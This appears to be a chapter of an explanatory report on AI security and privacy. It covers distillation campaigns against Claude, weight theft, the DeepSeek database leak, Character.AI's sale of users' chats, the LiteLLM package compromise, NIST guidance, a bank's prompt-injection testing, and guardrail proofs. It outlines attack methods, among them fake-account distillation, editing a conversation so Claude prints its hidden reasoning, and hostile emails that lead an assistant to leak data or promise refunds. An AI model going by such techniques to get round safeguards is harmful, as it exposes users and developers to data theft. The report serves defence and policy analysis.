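Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests. The average account sent fewer than 700 requests, and many of those would have looked harmless individually. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because many accounts sent near-identical prompts about the same few abilities. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

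Anthropic describes its evidence but does not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. However, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, and Google's case involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

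The advisory has at least one problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1, so either the dates are wrong or the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and said distillation is a common practice that US companies also use, according to a report in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its use of US models.

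### How much the answers helped

The US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, is more doubtful. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to make a noticeable difference. Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges might contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That would be substantial, since a comparable data set for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But the best models now also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and a developer cannot replace those attempts with another model's answers.

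Later events suggest that distillation matters to at least one company. Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because US developers had become better at preventing distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, so the safeguards had not stopped its work altogether.

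### What the US government has done

In April, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a White House memorandum accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill US models. AsiaOne reports that US officials raised the matter in July with Chinese regulators, who said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The September advisory recommends that US companies detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive.

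The IAPS policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes considering sanctions and adding the companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had not put any AI company on that list over distillation by mid-October.

The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November instead addresses computing power, requiring licences aimed at limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centres. This could still slow distillation, because a company needs chips to train the student model. The Business Times' sources say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

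### Stealing the weights themselves

Someone who distils a model through its public interface gets only an imitation and has to pay to train it, whereas a thief who copies the weight file gets the exact model, including any training text it has memorised, and can run it without the developer noticing. Protecting the weight file does not prevent distillation, because distillers use the same interface as paying customers.

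Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for weights in a 2024 report for the research institute RAND. Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defences could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
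| SL5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority |

The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed similar security levels for the techniques and design knowledge behind models. Such techniques and knowledge are harder to protect than a file because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

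Developers do not publicly state which level they meet, according to *Security*, a talk on model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. A customer who wants to compare suppliers by level would therefore have to ask each one. The speaker also says that some weights are still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. If the insurer holds the weights of a model fine-tuned on claims letters, it should check which level it meets itself, since a thief might be able to extract letters from the file.

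### Security breach, broken contract or competition

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that distillation is not theft under US law. Copyright does not protect a model's answers as the developer's work, because an AI system cannot be an author. Trade-secret law covers information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, so a distiller may well be breaking a contract. But since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate the federal computer-crime law, though using false identities to get back in after a ban might violate it.

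AI companies also copy each other's models this way. Sokhansanj quotes Elon Musk's testimony that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", including his own. Developers who complain about this copying trained their own models on other people's writing, sometimes including pirated books.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. If the developer of a distilled model then publishes its weights, anyone can use the abilities those safeguards restricted. Sokhansanj accepts that this would justify stronger measures but says nobody knows how much distillation contributes to the danger. He suggests that NIST's CAISI find out.

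His argument about trade secrets has an exception. He wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. The exception now looks more important because a later Anthropic support page, *Preserved thinking*, describes a way to obtain it. Claude's reasoning goes to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. A user could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic calls such editing a common technique in illicit distillation. If distillers obtained reasoning this way, they took something that Anthropic had tried to keep secret.

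Whether distillation counts as a security breach depends mostly on how the distiller obtained the outputs. A start-up that opens an account in its own name and trains a competing model on the answers has probably broken its contract, but it has not bypassed any security measure. Running thousands of fake accounts to evade a ban circumvents the developer's access controls, and extracting encrypted reasoning breaches confidentiality. The AI RMF makes this distinction less clear because it defines security as preventing unauthorised "use" as well as access, and unauthorised use could include a paying customer's breach of the terms.

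### What the defences cost honest users

Restricting access to token probabilities and biases prevents or slows the attack on the last layer, but developers use biases to control what a model writes, and researchers use token probabilities to study it. The insurer would need those probabilities to test whether a fine-tuned model had memorised its letters. Hiding them also does little to prevent distillation that uses only the model's text.

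Rate limits work poorly against campaigns spread over thousands of accounts. To halve the 16 million exchanges, Anthropic would have had to cap the average fraudulent account at about 330 requests in total, and an honest company could easily need more than that in a day. The distillers could also have opened more accounts.

Checking who customers are directly addresses the false identities. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most. Honest students and small companies therefore face extra checks, though they may have the least paperwork to prove who they are.

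Software that looks for suspicious accounts will also flag some honest ones. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so 30% of the flagged accounts would be honest.

Subtly altering answers, as the agencies advise, is therefore riskier than closing accounts. An honest customer can complain about a closed account but may never notice slightly worse answers. If a detector wrongly flagged the insurer, the insurer's staff might decide claims using summaries that the supplier had deliberately made worse. Distillers are better prepared than honest customers because, according to the advisory, they already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

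A developer could also watermark its model's text by nudging word choices into a pattern that software can recognise. Another model trained on enough of this text might pick up the pattern, which would help to prove copying afterwards but would not prevent it. Someone copying the model could weaken the watermark by having a different model rewrite the answers, and a stronger watermark might make the text worse for all users.

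Anthropic protects Claude's reasoning with a more targeted check. The programming interface now returns an error if the conversation before any piece of reasoning has been changed. Developers who edit earlier messages for legitimate reasons, such as shortening a long conversation, have to change their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning. The check applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through the programming interface. For several other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

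In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the distillation it recognises, so that figure would leave out campaigns disguised as ordinary customer use. Z.AI's reported delay is some independent evidence that the defences work.

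## Stored chats and software packages: DeepSeek, Character.AI and LiteLLM

A company can lose control of AI data without any attack on a model. The AI RMF lists insecure data storage and software among the risks that AI shares with other software. An open database at DeepSeek and altered versions of the LiteLLM software package are clear examples. The sale of Character.AI is a less clear one, because the company itself offered its users' chats to bidders and nobody broke in.

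### An open database at DeepSeek

In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model had suddenly made the Chinese company famous, researchers at the security firm Wiz checked what an outsider could reach on its systems. Within minutes, they found a database that anyone could use without a password. Most of the roughly 30 web addresses they found were harmless, such as those for the chatbot and its documentation, but two had unusual open ports (numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections) that led to the database.

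One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An intruder could have run any command on the database from a web browser. Depending on the database's settings, they might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the server. The researchers did not test this, because they limited themselves to listing what the database contained.

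DeepSeek "promptly secured" the database after Wiz reported it, but Wiz does not say how many hours or days that took. It also does not estimate how many people's chats were in the logs or how long the database had been open. One request can produce several log entries, so a million entries could come from far fewer chats. Wiz does not report that anyone else found the database, though anyone who looked could have found it as quickly as Wiz did.

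### Why chat logs reveal so much

People write to a chatbot in full sentences, explain their circumstances and answer its follow-up questions, sometimes for months under one account. The resulting logs tend to hold more personal detail than a shop's purchase records or a search engine's logs of short queries. Removing the account name would not make a chat log anonymous, since a language model can often identify the writer from those details.

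Workplace logs can also contain copies of other records. If the hypothetical insurer logs every prompt, the logs will include the claims letters retrieved for its assistant. Every engineer who fixes faults may then be able to read those letters, even if only claims staff can open the original database.

Companies have good reasons to keep logs. Engineers use them to find faults, and Anthropic recognised distillation campaigns by comparing prompts from many accounts. One compromise is to delete the text of chats after a few weeks and keep only the times, account numbers and tool actions for longer. Investigators could still see that an agent had sent a file in March, but might not be able to find the hidden instruction that told the agent to send it.

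### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including "therapists". It faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It sought to sell or license substantially all its assets "free and clear" of others' claims on them, according to a court notice it reproduced as *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

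The assets in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale included its models, training data and users' conversations, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had filed a court notice describing tests by two consumer groups, in which a chatbot posing as a therapist told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The attorneys general set nine conditions for a sale, but the standard contract for bidders included none of them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

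On 16 November, a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition signed a contract to buy the service for $10 million. The company had existed for one day when it made its bid, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order moving the chats without users' further consent, and that the privacy promises would end once the sale closed.

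The coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general when it objected to this sale in late November. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included chats and IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which describes the same release, says that each chat was linked to the user's profile and that the company had given risk scores to users it had flagged. Duncan (2026) wrote for Oregon's Department of Justice in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the buyer would have had no duty to honour deletion requests.

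Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. Under US bankruptcy law, a court may approve a sale that would break such a policy, but only after an independent ombudsman has advised the court.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The next day, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move with the service so that people can keep using it. Under the terms of the sale, the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

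Excluding minors meets much of the states' objection, but it leaves gaps. A child who signed up with an adult's date of birth presumably counts as an adult. The company does not explain in its statement what will happen to the minors' chats left out of the sale. The buyer is also getting the AI models, which may have memorised passages from minors' chats if Character.AI trained them on those chats. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale of the models until it knew how the company had built them.

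According to the same statement, the buyer is "committed to maintaining" the company's privacy standards for adults. A judge could make that commitment enforceable by writing it into the sale order. Otherwise, people who confided in a chatbot will depend on the goodwill of a buyer that did not exist when most of them wrote.

Character.AI could have avoided part of this dispute by deleting old chats. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations. Many of the minors' chats on offer a year later therefore probably dated from before that change.

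### How attackers altered LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions there, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software automatically. According to Akamai, a hacking group called TeamPCP had put malicious code into 76 of the 77 tagged versions of a Trivy component on 19 March. The code ran on the systems that organisations use to build and test software, and apparently gave the group access to the credentials stored there. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives this as the suspected route into the project's PyPI account.

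The attackers then uploaded their versions to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. They did not alter the public source code, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

The malicious code looked for cloud and database passwords, keys used to log in to other computers, and secrets in environment variables (settings that programs read when they start). It encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the code ran only when a program loaded the affected part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The file's extension, .pth, is also common for AI models, but this file contained no model.

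A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. The file they added kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, according to the security company Integrity360. FutureSearch (2026) was the first to report the problem to PyPI. Hundreds of automated accounts then flooded the public discussion of the flaw, and someone using the owner's account closed the discussion.

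### How many users LiteLLM's altered versions reached

LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI itself blocked the package and received the first report only after 79 minutes. LiteLLM also advises anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check their systems.

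People and automated systems downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 258,000 over the same period. On that basis, roughly 46% of installations fetched the newest version automatically. The others presumably requested a specific older version and were safe.

There were fewer victims than downloads, since one company's build system may install the same package hundreds of times a day. Some victims had never chosen LiteLLM, because another package, such as a framework for building agents, had installed it. Customers were not affected if they used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with fixed versions of everything it needs.

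Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, which confirmed a breach but did not answer questions about the claim.

### Why AI gateways concentrate credentials

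LiteLLM can also run as a gateway, a server that all of a company's AI requests pass through. A program that uses a commercial model has to send a secret key with each request so the supplier knows whom to bill. Without a gateway, ten programs that each use three suppliers might hold 30 keys on ten machines. A gateway stores the three suppliers' keys itself and gives each program its own limited key.

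This arrangement helps security because there are fewer copies of the important keys and staff can replace them in one place. But an intruder who controls the gateway gets all of them and can read the prompts and answers that pass through. The gateway's server may also hold the password to the database where it records usage. If the insurer kept the password for its claims database there too, a thief could copy the letters directly, without extracting anything from a model or tricking an assistant.

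*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, published by Mozilla.ai, describes the attacker as compromising one package and getting "the keys to everything". That is a fair description for a developer's laptop that holds passwords for every system the developer works on, but it overstates what happened at a careful company, because the code could take only what it could reach on the machine. Attackers can also use stolen keys to alter other packages. PyPI's report covers a second package, telnyx, whose altered versions also followed from the Trivy compromise.

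### Model files that can run code

Downloading a model can carry the same risk as installing a package. Many older models are stored in pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call other functions on the computer. Whoever makes the file can add a call that copies passwords or installs a program. The call runs as soon as someone loads the model.

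The safetensors format avoids this. The file begins with the name, size, number type and position of each block of weights, and the rest is just numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular library for building models, also block by default any pickle file that calls functions outside an approved list.

A safe format protects the computer, but a supplier can still hide a backdoor in the model's weights. Some models also come with separate Python code that the customer has to run, and that code could be malicious. A bug in the loading software could also let a malformed file do harm in any format. The insurer could therefore accept only safetensors files where possible, and test unfamiliar models on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or internet connection.

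### Which ordinary safeguards would have helped

| Failure | Most useful safeguard | A safeguard that would have helped little |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open database | A password, and a firewall that blocks outside connections | Deleting logs after 30 days |
| Sale of Character.AI's chats | Deleting chats the service no longer needs | Passwords and access rules |
| Altered LiteLLM versions | Fixed versions with checked hashes | Reviewing the public source code |
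| A model file that runs code | A format without instructions | Testing the model's answers |

DeepSeek's oldest log entry was 23 days old when Wiz published its findings on 29 January, so a 30-day retention limit would not have removed any entries. A short retention period limits the damage from a leak, but a popular chatbot can collect a great deal of sensitive text in three weeks. At Character.AI, access rules could not stop the company from selling its own database, but keeping less data would have limited what it could sell.

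To protect against altered packages, PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version of each package and a hash of its contents. A version number alone is not enough, because an attacker with a stolen account could add a new file to an old release. PyPI now rejects files added to releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI notice quoted by Willison (2026). PyPI had not seen anyone use this attack, and a hash would protect against it anyway.

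Fixed versions become dangerous if nobody updates them, since old software has known flaws. PyPI suggests waiting about three days before installing a new release, except for security fixes. That wait would have been more than long enough to avoid the altered version of LiteLLM. But it depends on someone else finding the problem in the meantime, and the LiteLLM problem was found by a company that had installed the altered version.

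LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since the attack. If it keeps the signing key separate from the account that publishes releases, an attacker who steals only the account cannot produce a valid signature, but one who controls the build system may still be able to sign malicious files. PyPI encourages developers to publish with credentials that expire quickly instead of passwords that work for months.

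An inventory of software components would have shortened the response, though it would not have stopped the attack. The insurer could have searched the inventory for LiteLLM, including copies that other packages had installed, and replaced every password on the affected machines that afternoon.

Limiting outgoing connections might have prevented the theft even where the malicious code ran. A gateway needs to contact only a few AI suppliers and internal systems, so its owner can block everything else. The malicious code would then have collected the passwords but been unable to send them out. The same measure blocks the route that an attack like EchoLeak needs to send out data.

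### Whether ordinary security matters more

After finding DeepSeek's database, Wiz argued that attention goes to futuristic threats while "the real dangers often come from basic risks". The record of known harm supports this conclusion, though Wiz has an interest in it because it sells cloud security. The LiteLLM attack took credentials from companies, while EchoLeak has no known victims. Most of the evidence on training-data extraction, poisoning and altered signs comes from researchers' experiments.

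The record probably overrepresents ordinary breaches, though, because they are easier to notice than attacks on models. The altered versions of LiteLLM left a file that anyone could search for and crashed a computer within about an hour, whereas an EchoLeak attack would have left almost no trace.

The two sets of defences also address different risks. A password on every database and a hash for every package would not have stopped EchoLeak, nor would a model that resisted every hidden instruction have protected DeepSeek's users.

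Ordinary safeguards have fewer drawbacks, which is a stronger reason to start with them. A database password is nearly free and does not make a model's answers worse, whereas VaultGemma's privacy guarantee made it much less capable. An insurer that has not yet secured its logs and pinned its package versions would gain little from buying a filter for malicious prompts.

Once the insurer has done that work, the remaining risk depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If the assistant only answers staff questions from the insurer's own manuals, a stolen password is probably still the main risk. If it reads letters from strangers and can send email, instructions hidden in those letters are likely to be the larger risk, and spending more on passwords and package checks will barely reduce it.

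## NIST's profiles and security controls for AI systems

Under the AI RMF, organisations assess the security and privacy risks of their AI systems, but the framework does not specify which attacks to test or which safeguards to install. NIST has been adding that detail in two profiles and a set of control overlays. A profile adapts a framework's goals to one field, while an overlay adapts a catalogue of controls (specific safeguards such as access rules and logs) to one kind of system. The table lists these documents from most general to most specific, and only the first two are finished.

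| Document | What it gives an organisation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Outcomes for managing all AI risks | Final since January 2023, under revision |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Suggested actions for 12 risks of generative AI | Final since July 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Cybersecurity outcomes with priorities for AI | Preliminary draft from December 2025 |
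| Control overlays (IR 8605 series) | Controls adapted to five uses of AI | Outline of one overlay from January 2026 |

### The Generative AI Profile

The Generative AI Profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including data privacy and information security. It suggests more than 200 actions for managing these risks, grouped under the AI RMF's four functions.

Data privacy covers the leakage, unauthorised use and disclosure of personal data, and the identification of people in supposedly anonymous data. NIST includes training text that a model has memorised and facts it infers about someone by combining sources. Information security covers both the ways generative AI can make hacking easier, such as finding software flaws or writing phishing emails, and the new targets it gives attackers, such as training data and model weights.

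Unlike the AI RMF, the profile covers both direct prompt injection, which the user types, and indirect prompt injection. Under Measure 2.7, NIST suggests that testers attack the system with prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction. A team that had not considered hostile emails would find prompt injection on this list. But NIST leaves the organisation to decide how many successful attacks are acceptable.

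### The Cyber AI Profile

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, start from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to protecting any computer system. Its six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The draft profile applies them to three focus areas:

- Secure, which means protecting an organisation's own AI systems;
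- Defend, which means using AI for cybersecurity, for example to sort through alerts;
- Thwart, which means preparing for attackers who use AI.

Each function is divided into outcomes, such as "Vulnerabilities in assets are identified, validated, and recorded" (ID.RA-01). The draft adds considerations about AI to these outcomes and proposes a priority for each one in each focus area: 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). The same outcome can therefore be urgent for a company that runs an AI assistant and less urgent for one that only wants to prepare for AI-written phishing. The ratings help a company decide what to do first, but they do not set a required level of security.

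*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a January 2026 workshop supported the draft but wanted changes. They asked for more examples involving agents, which may need special treatment in all three focus areas. They also wanted illustrative use cases and a format they could filter, such as a workbook. Many found AI systems hard to test, and smaller organisations in particular needed help with implementation. But participants also asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that new technology would soon make them useless.

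These requests conflict because the details that make a worked example about an email assistant useful will also make it go out of date quickly. NIST could keep the profile general and put the details in the overlays, but that will only help once the overlays exist.

NIST held three more online sessions in April and May, on the profile's elements, technical content and usability. It received more than 1,400 comments at the January workshop and during the public comment period. The project's web page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The next version will be the initial public draft, so a final profile is at least two versions away.

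### From a general control to an AI-specific one

The overlays draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of computer systems, which US federal agencies have to use. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five overlays:

- generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- predictive AI, such as software that reviews CVs or assesses credit applications;
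- a single AI agent;
- several agents that work together;
- the work of AI developers.

NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January, with 11 sample controls and a list of 48 more under consideration. Some of the 48, such as differential privacy and records of where components came from, address risks that are specific to AI or especially important for it. Others protect ordinary equipment, including one for automatic voltage controls.

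One of the samples, RA-05, covers vulnerability scanning, in which software looks for known flaws. Under the catalogue's general control, an organisation scans its systems and applications at a frequency it chooses, and again when someone reports a new flaw that could affect them. The outline specifies scans "at system deployment, after significant AI model or pipeline changes" and at intervals based on the organisation's risk assessment. NIST also advises organisations to adapt their scans to machine-learning frameworks, frequently updated libraries and model files.

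The new wording is an improvement because a company that scans every quarter might otherwise run a new model for almost three months before checking it. But NIST still leaves the organisation to choose the interval between routine scans.

The outline also matches RA-05 to two entries in NIST's 2025 attack catalogue, targeted poisoning and model poisoning. An ordinary scanner can detect package versions with published flaws, such as the altered LiteLLM releases, but not 250 poisoned documents in a model's training data. NIST may have to revisit these matches anyway, because Vassilev and colleagues are already revising the catalogue.

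Other samples may not transfer from predictive AI to assistants. SI-03(08), for example, recommends checking incoming data for system commands. That makes sense for a model that receives sensor readings, but it would not protect an email assistant from instructions in ordinary English.

NIST planned to release drafts of an overview and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated in October and lists nothing newer than the January outline. The overlays for generative AI and agents come later in the series, although these systems are the most exposed to hostile emails.

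### A bank assistant that reads customers' email

A bank can still use the finished documents to manage such a system. Suppose the bank wants an assistant to read customers' emails, look up account records and reply. The first version can search every customer's records and send routine replies by itself.

**Govern.** The bank makes its head of customer service responsible for the risk and gives her the authority to switch the assistant off. It sets limits before testing so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. It also inventories the model and its version, the supplier, the email system, the customer database, the software packages, the logs, and each part's permissions.

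**Map.** Staff note that anyone with an email address can put text in the model's prompt. They rank indirect prompt injection as the main threat, followed by impostors who use a customer's email account. The other risks they list are account data copied into the logs, compromised packages and a backdoor in the supplier's model. The bank decides not to fine-tune the model on customers' emails, so the model cannot memorise them.

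Under the Measure function, people who did not build the assistant attack a copy of it that contains only invented customers. They know which safeguards are in place and rewrite their emails after each failed attempt. They count two kinds of harmful reply in 600 attempts.

| Harmful reply | Bank's limit | First version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's data | Below 0.5%, with 95% confidence | 18 (3%) | 0 |
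| Promises a refund that nobody authorised | 2% of attempts | 30 (5%) | 9 (1.5%) |

The limit for leaked data is stricter because the bank can correct a mistaken promise but cannot undo a leak. The limit also determines the size of the test. If attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, 600 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, so the bank needs about 600 failed attacks in a row to meet its limit.

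**Manage.** The first version fails on both counts. The bank therefore requires customers to log in before sending a message, and uses ordinary software to restrict each search to the logged-in customer's records. This follows the principle of least privilege (control AC-06 in the January outline), under which NIST suggests giving AI services their own identities and access to specific data only. The bank also adds instructions about refunds to the prompt and has an employee approve any reply that mentions a refund.

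The changed version passes. The restriction on searches is better evidence against data leaks than the 600 failed attacks are, because the testers may have missed an attack that a criminal would find. A model cannot reveal another customer's balance if it never receives that balance, although a bug in the access software could still cause a leak.

Some risk remains. If attackers send ten malicious messages a day and 1.5% of them work, the assistant will write about 55 unauthorised promises a year. If employees catch nine out of ten, five or six will reach customers. The head of customer service accepts this risk in writing and sets a date to review it. The bank will repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the bank gives the assistant a new tool, much as the outline recommends for scans.

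The bank can use the AI RMF's functions to order its work and the Generative AI Profile to help list threats. But it had to choose the 0.5% and 2% limits itself, and another bank could follow the same guidance and set limits ten times as high.

### What NIST's proof about guardrails establishes

The bank's results apply only to attacks similar to those its testers tried. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters, rules and training meant to stop a model from doing what its operator forbids. NIST presented the proof as support for replacing one-time security with continuous monitoring and updating.

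Apostol Vassilev, lead author on NIST's attack catalogues, published the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), an article in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. He adapted Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, according to which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

In the preprint, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. An organisation's policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. Vassilev's theorem is that for any checker, there is a true statement about a forbidden prompt that it can never verify. The argument has four steps:

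1. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some forbidden prompt. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
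4. This program contains the number n, but writing n takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is 1 million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It would output a prompt that supposedly no program of 1 million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

The unverifiable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can work without that length. For example, a policy might forbid every prompt that contains the word "password". The theorem applies because there are infinitely many such prompts, yet a one-line filter can block them all.

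Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST's announcement repeats this. The conclusion does not follow from the theorem. To establish it, he would have to prove that no checker can correctly identify every harmful prompt. It is still plausible for policies about meaning, because people can express the same harmful request in countless ways.

Vassilev gives a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. But the length limit makes the number of forbidden prompts finite, so programs of n bits or fewer may be able to output all of them. The statement in step 1 is then false for every forbidden prompt, and the argument no longer produces a true statement that the checker cannot verify. Vassilev still counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker does not verify the false statement. His practical point, that there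 are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all, is sounder.

The theorem also doesn't show whether updates help. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the theorem applies to it too. Vassilev argues separately for updating, on the grounds that prompts which beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. CAISI's hijacking tests give more direct support for continued testing. Newly developed attacks worked far more often than existing ones, which is a good reason for the bank not to rely on last year's test.

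### When repeated repairs are enough

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, accept that fixed guardrails are incomplete and ask when updating them would be enough. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and in every round of testing the defenders have at least a probability q of finding any given attack that still works. They repair every attack they find, and later updates never undo a repair. Then

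probability that any attack still works after t rounds ≤ N × (1 − q)ᵗ

If there are 10,000 attacks and each round has a 1% chance of finding each one, the formula gives at least 95% confidence that none is left after 1,221 rounds, or about 23 years of weekly tests. If the chance of finding each attack rises to 10%, 123 rounds are enough, which is a little over two years. The number of attacks matters much less. With a million attacks and a 1% chance, the defenders would need 1,682 rounds, only 38% more than with 10,000.

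The bank should therefore care more about how well its testers search than about how many attacks may exist. If the testers have no chance of finding an attack, repeating the same test will never lead to a fix.

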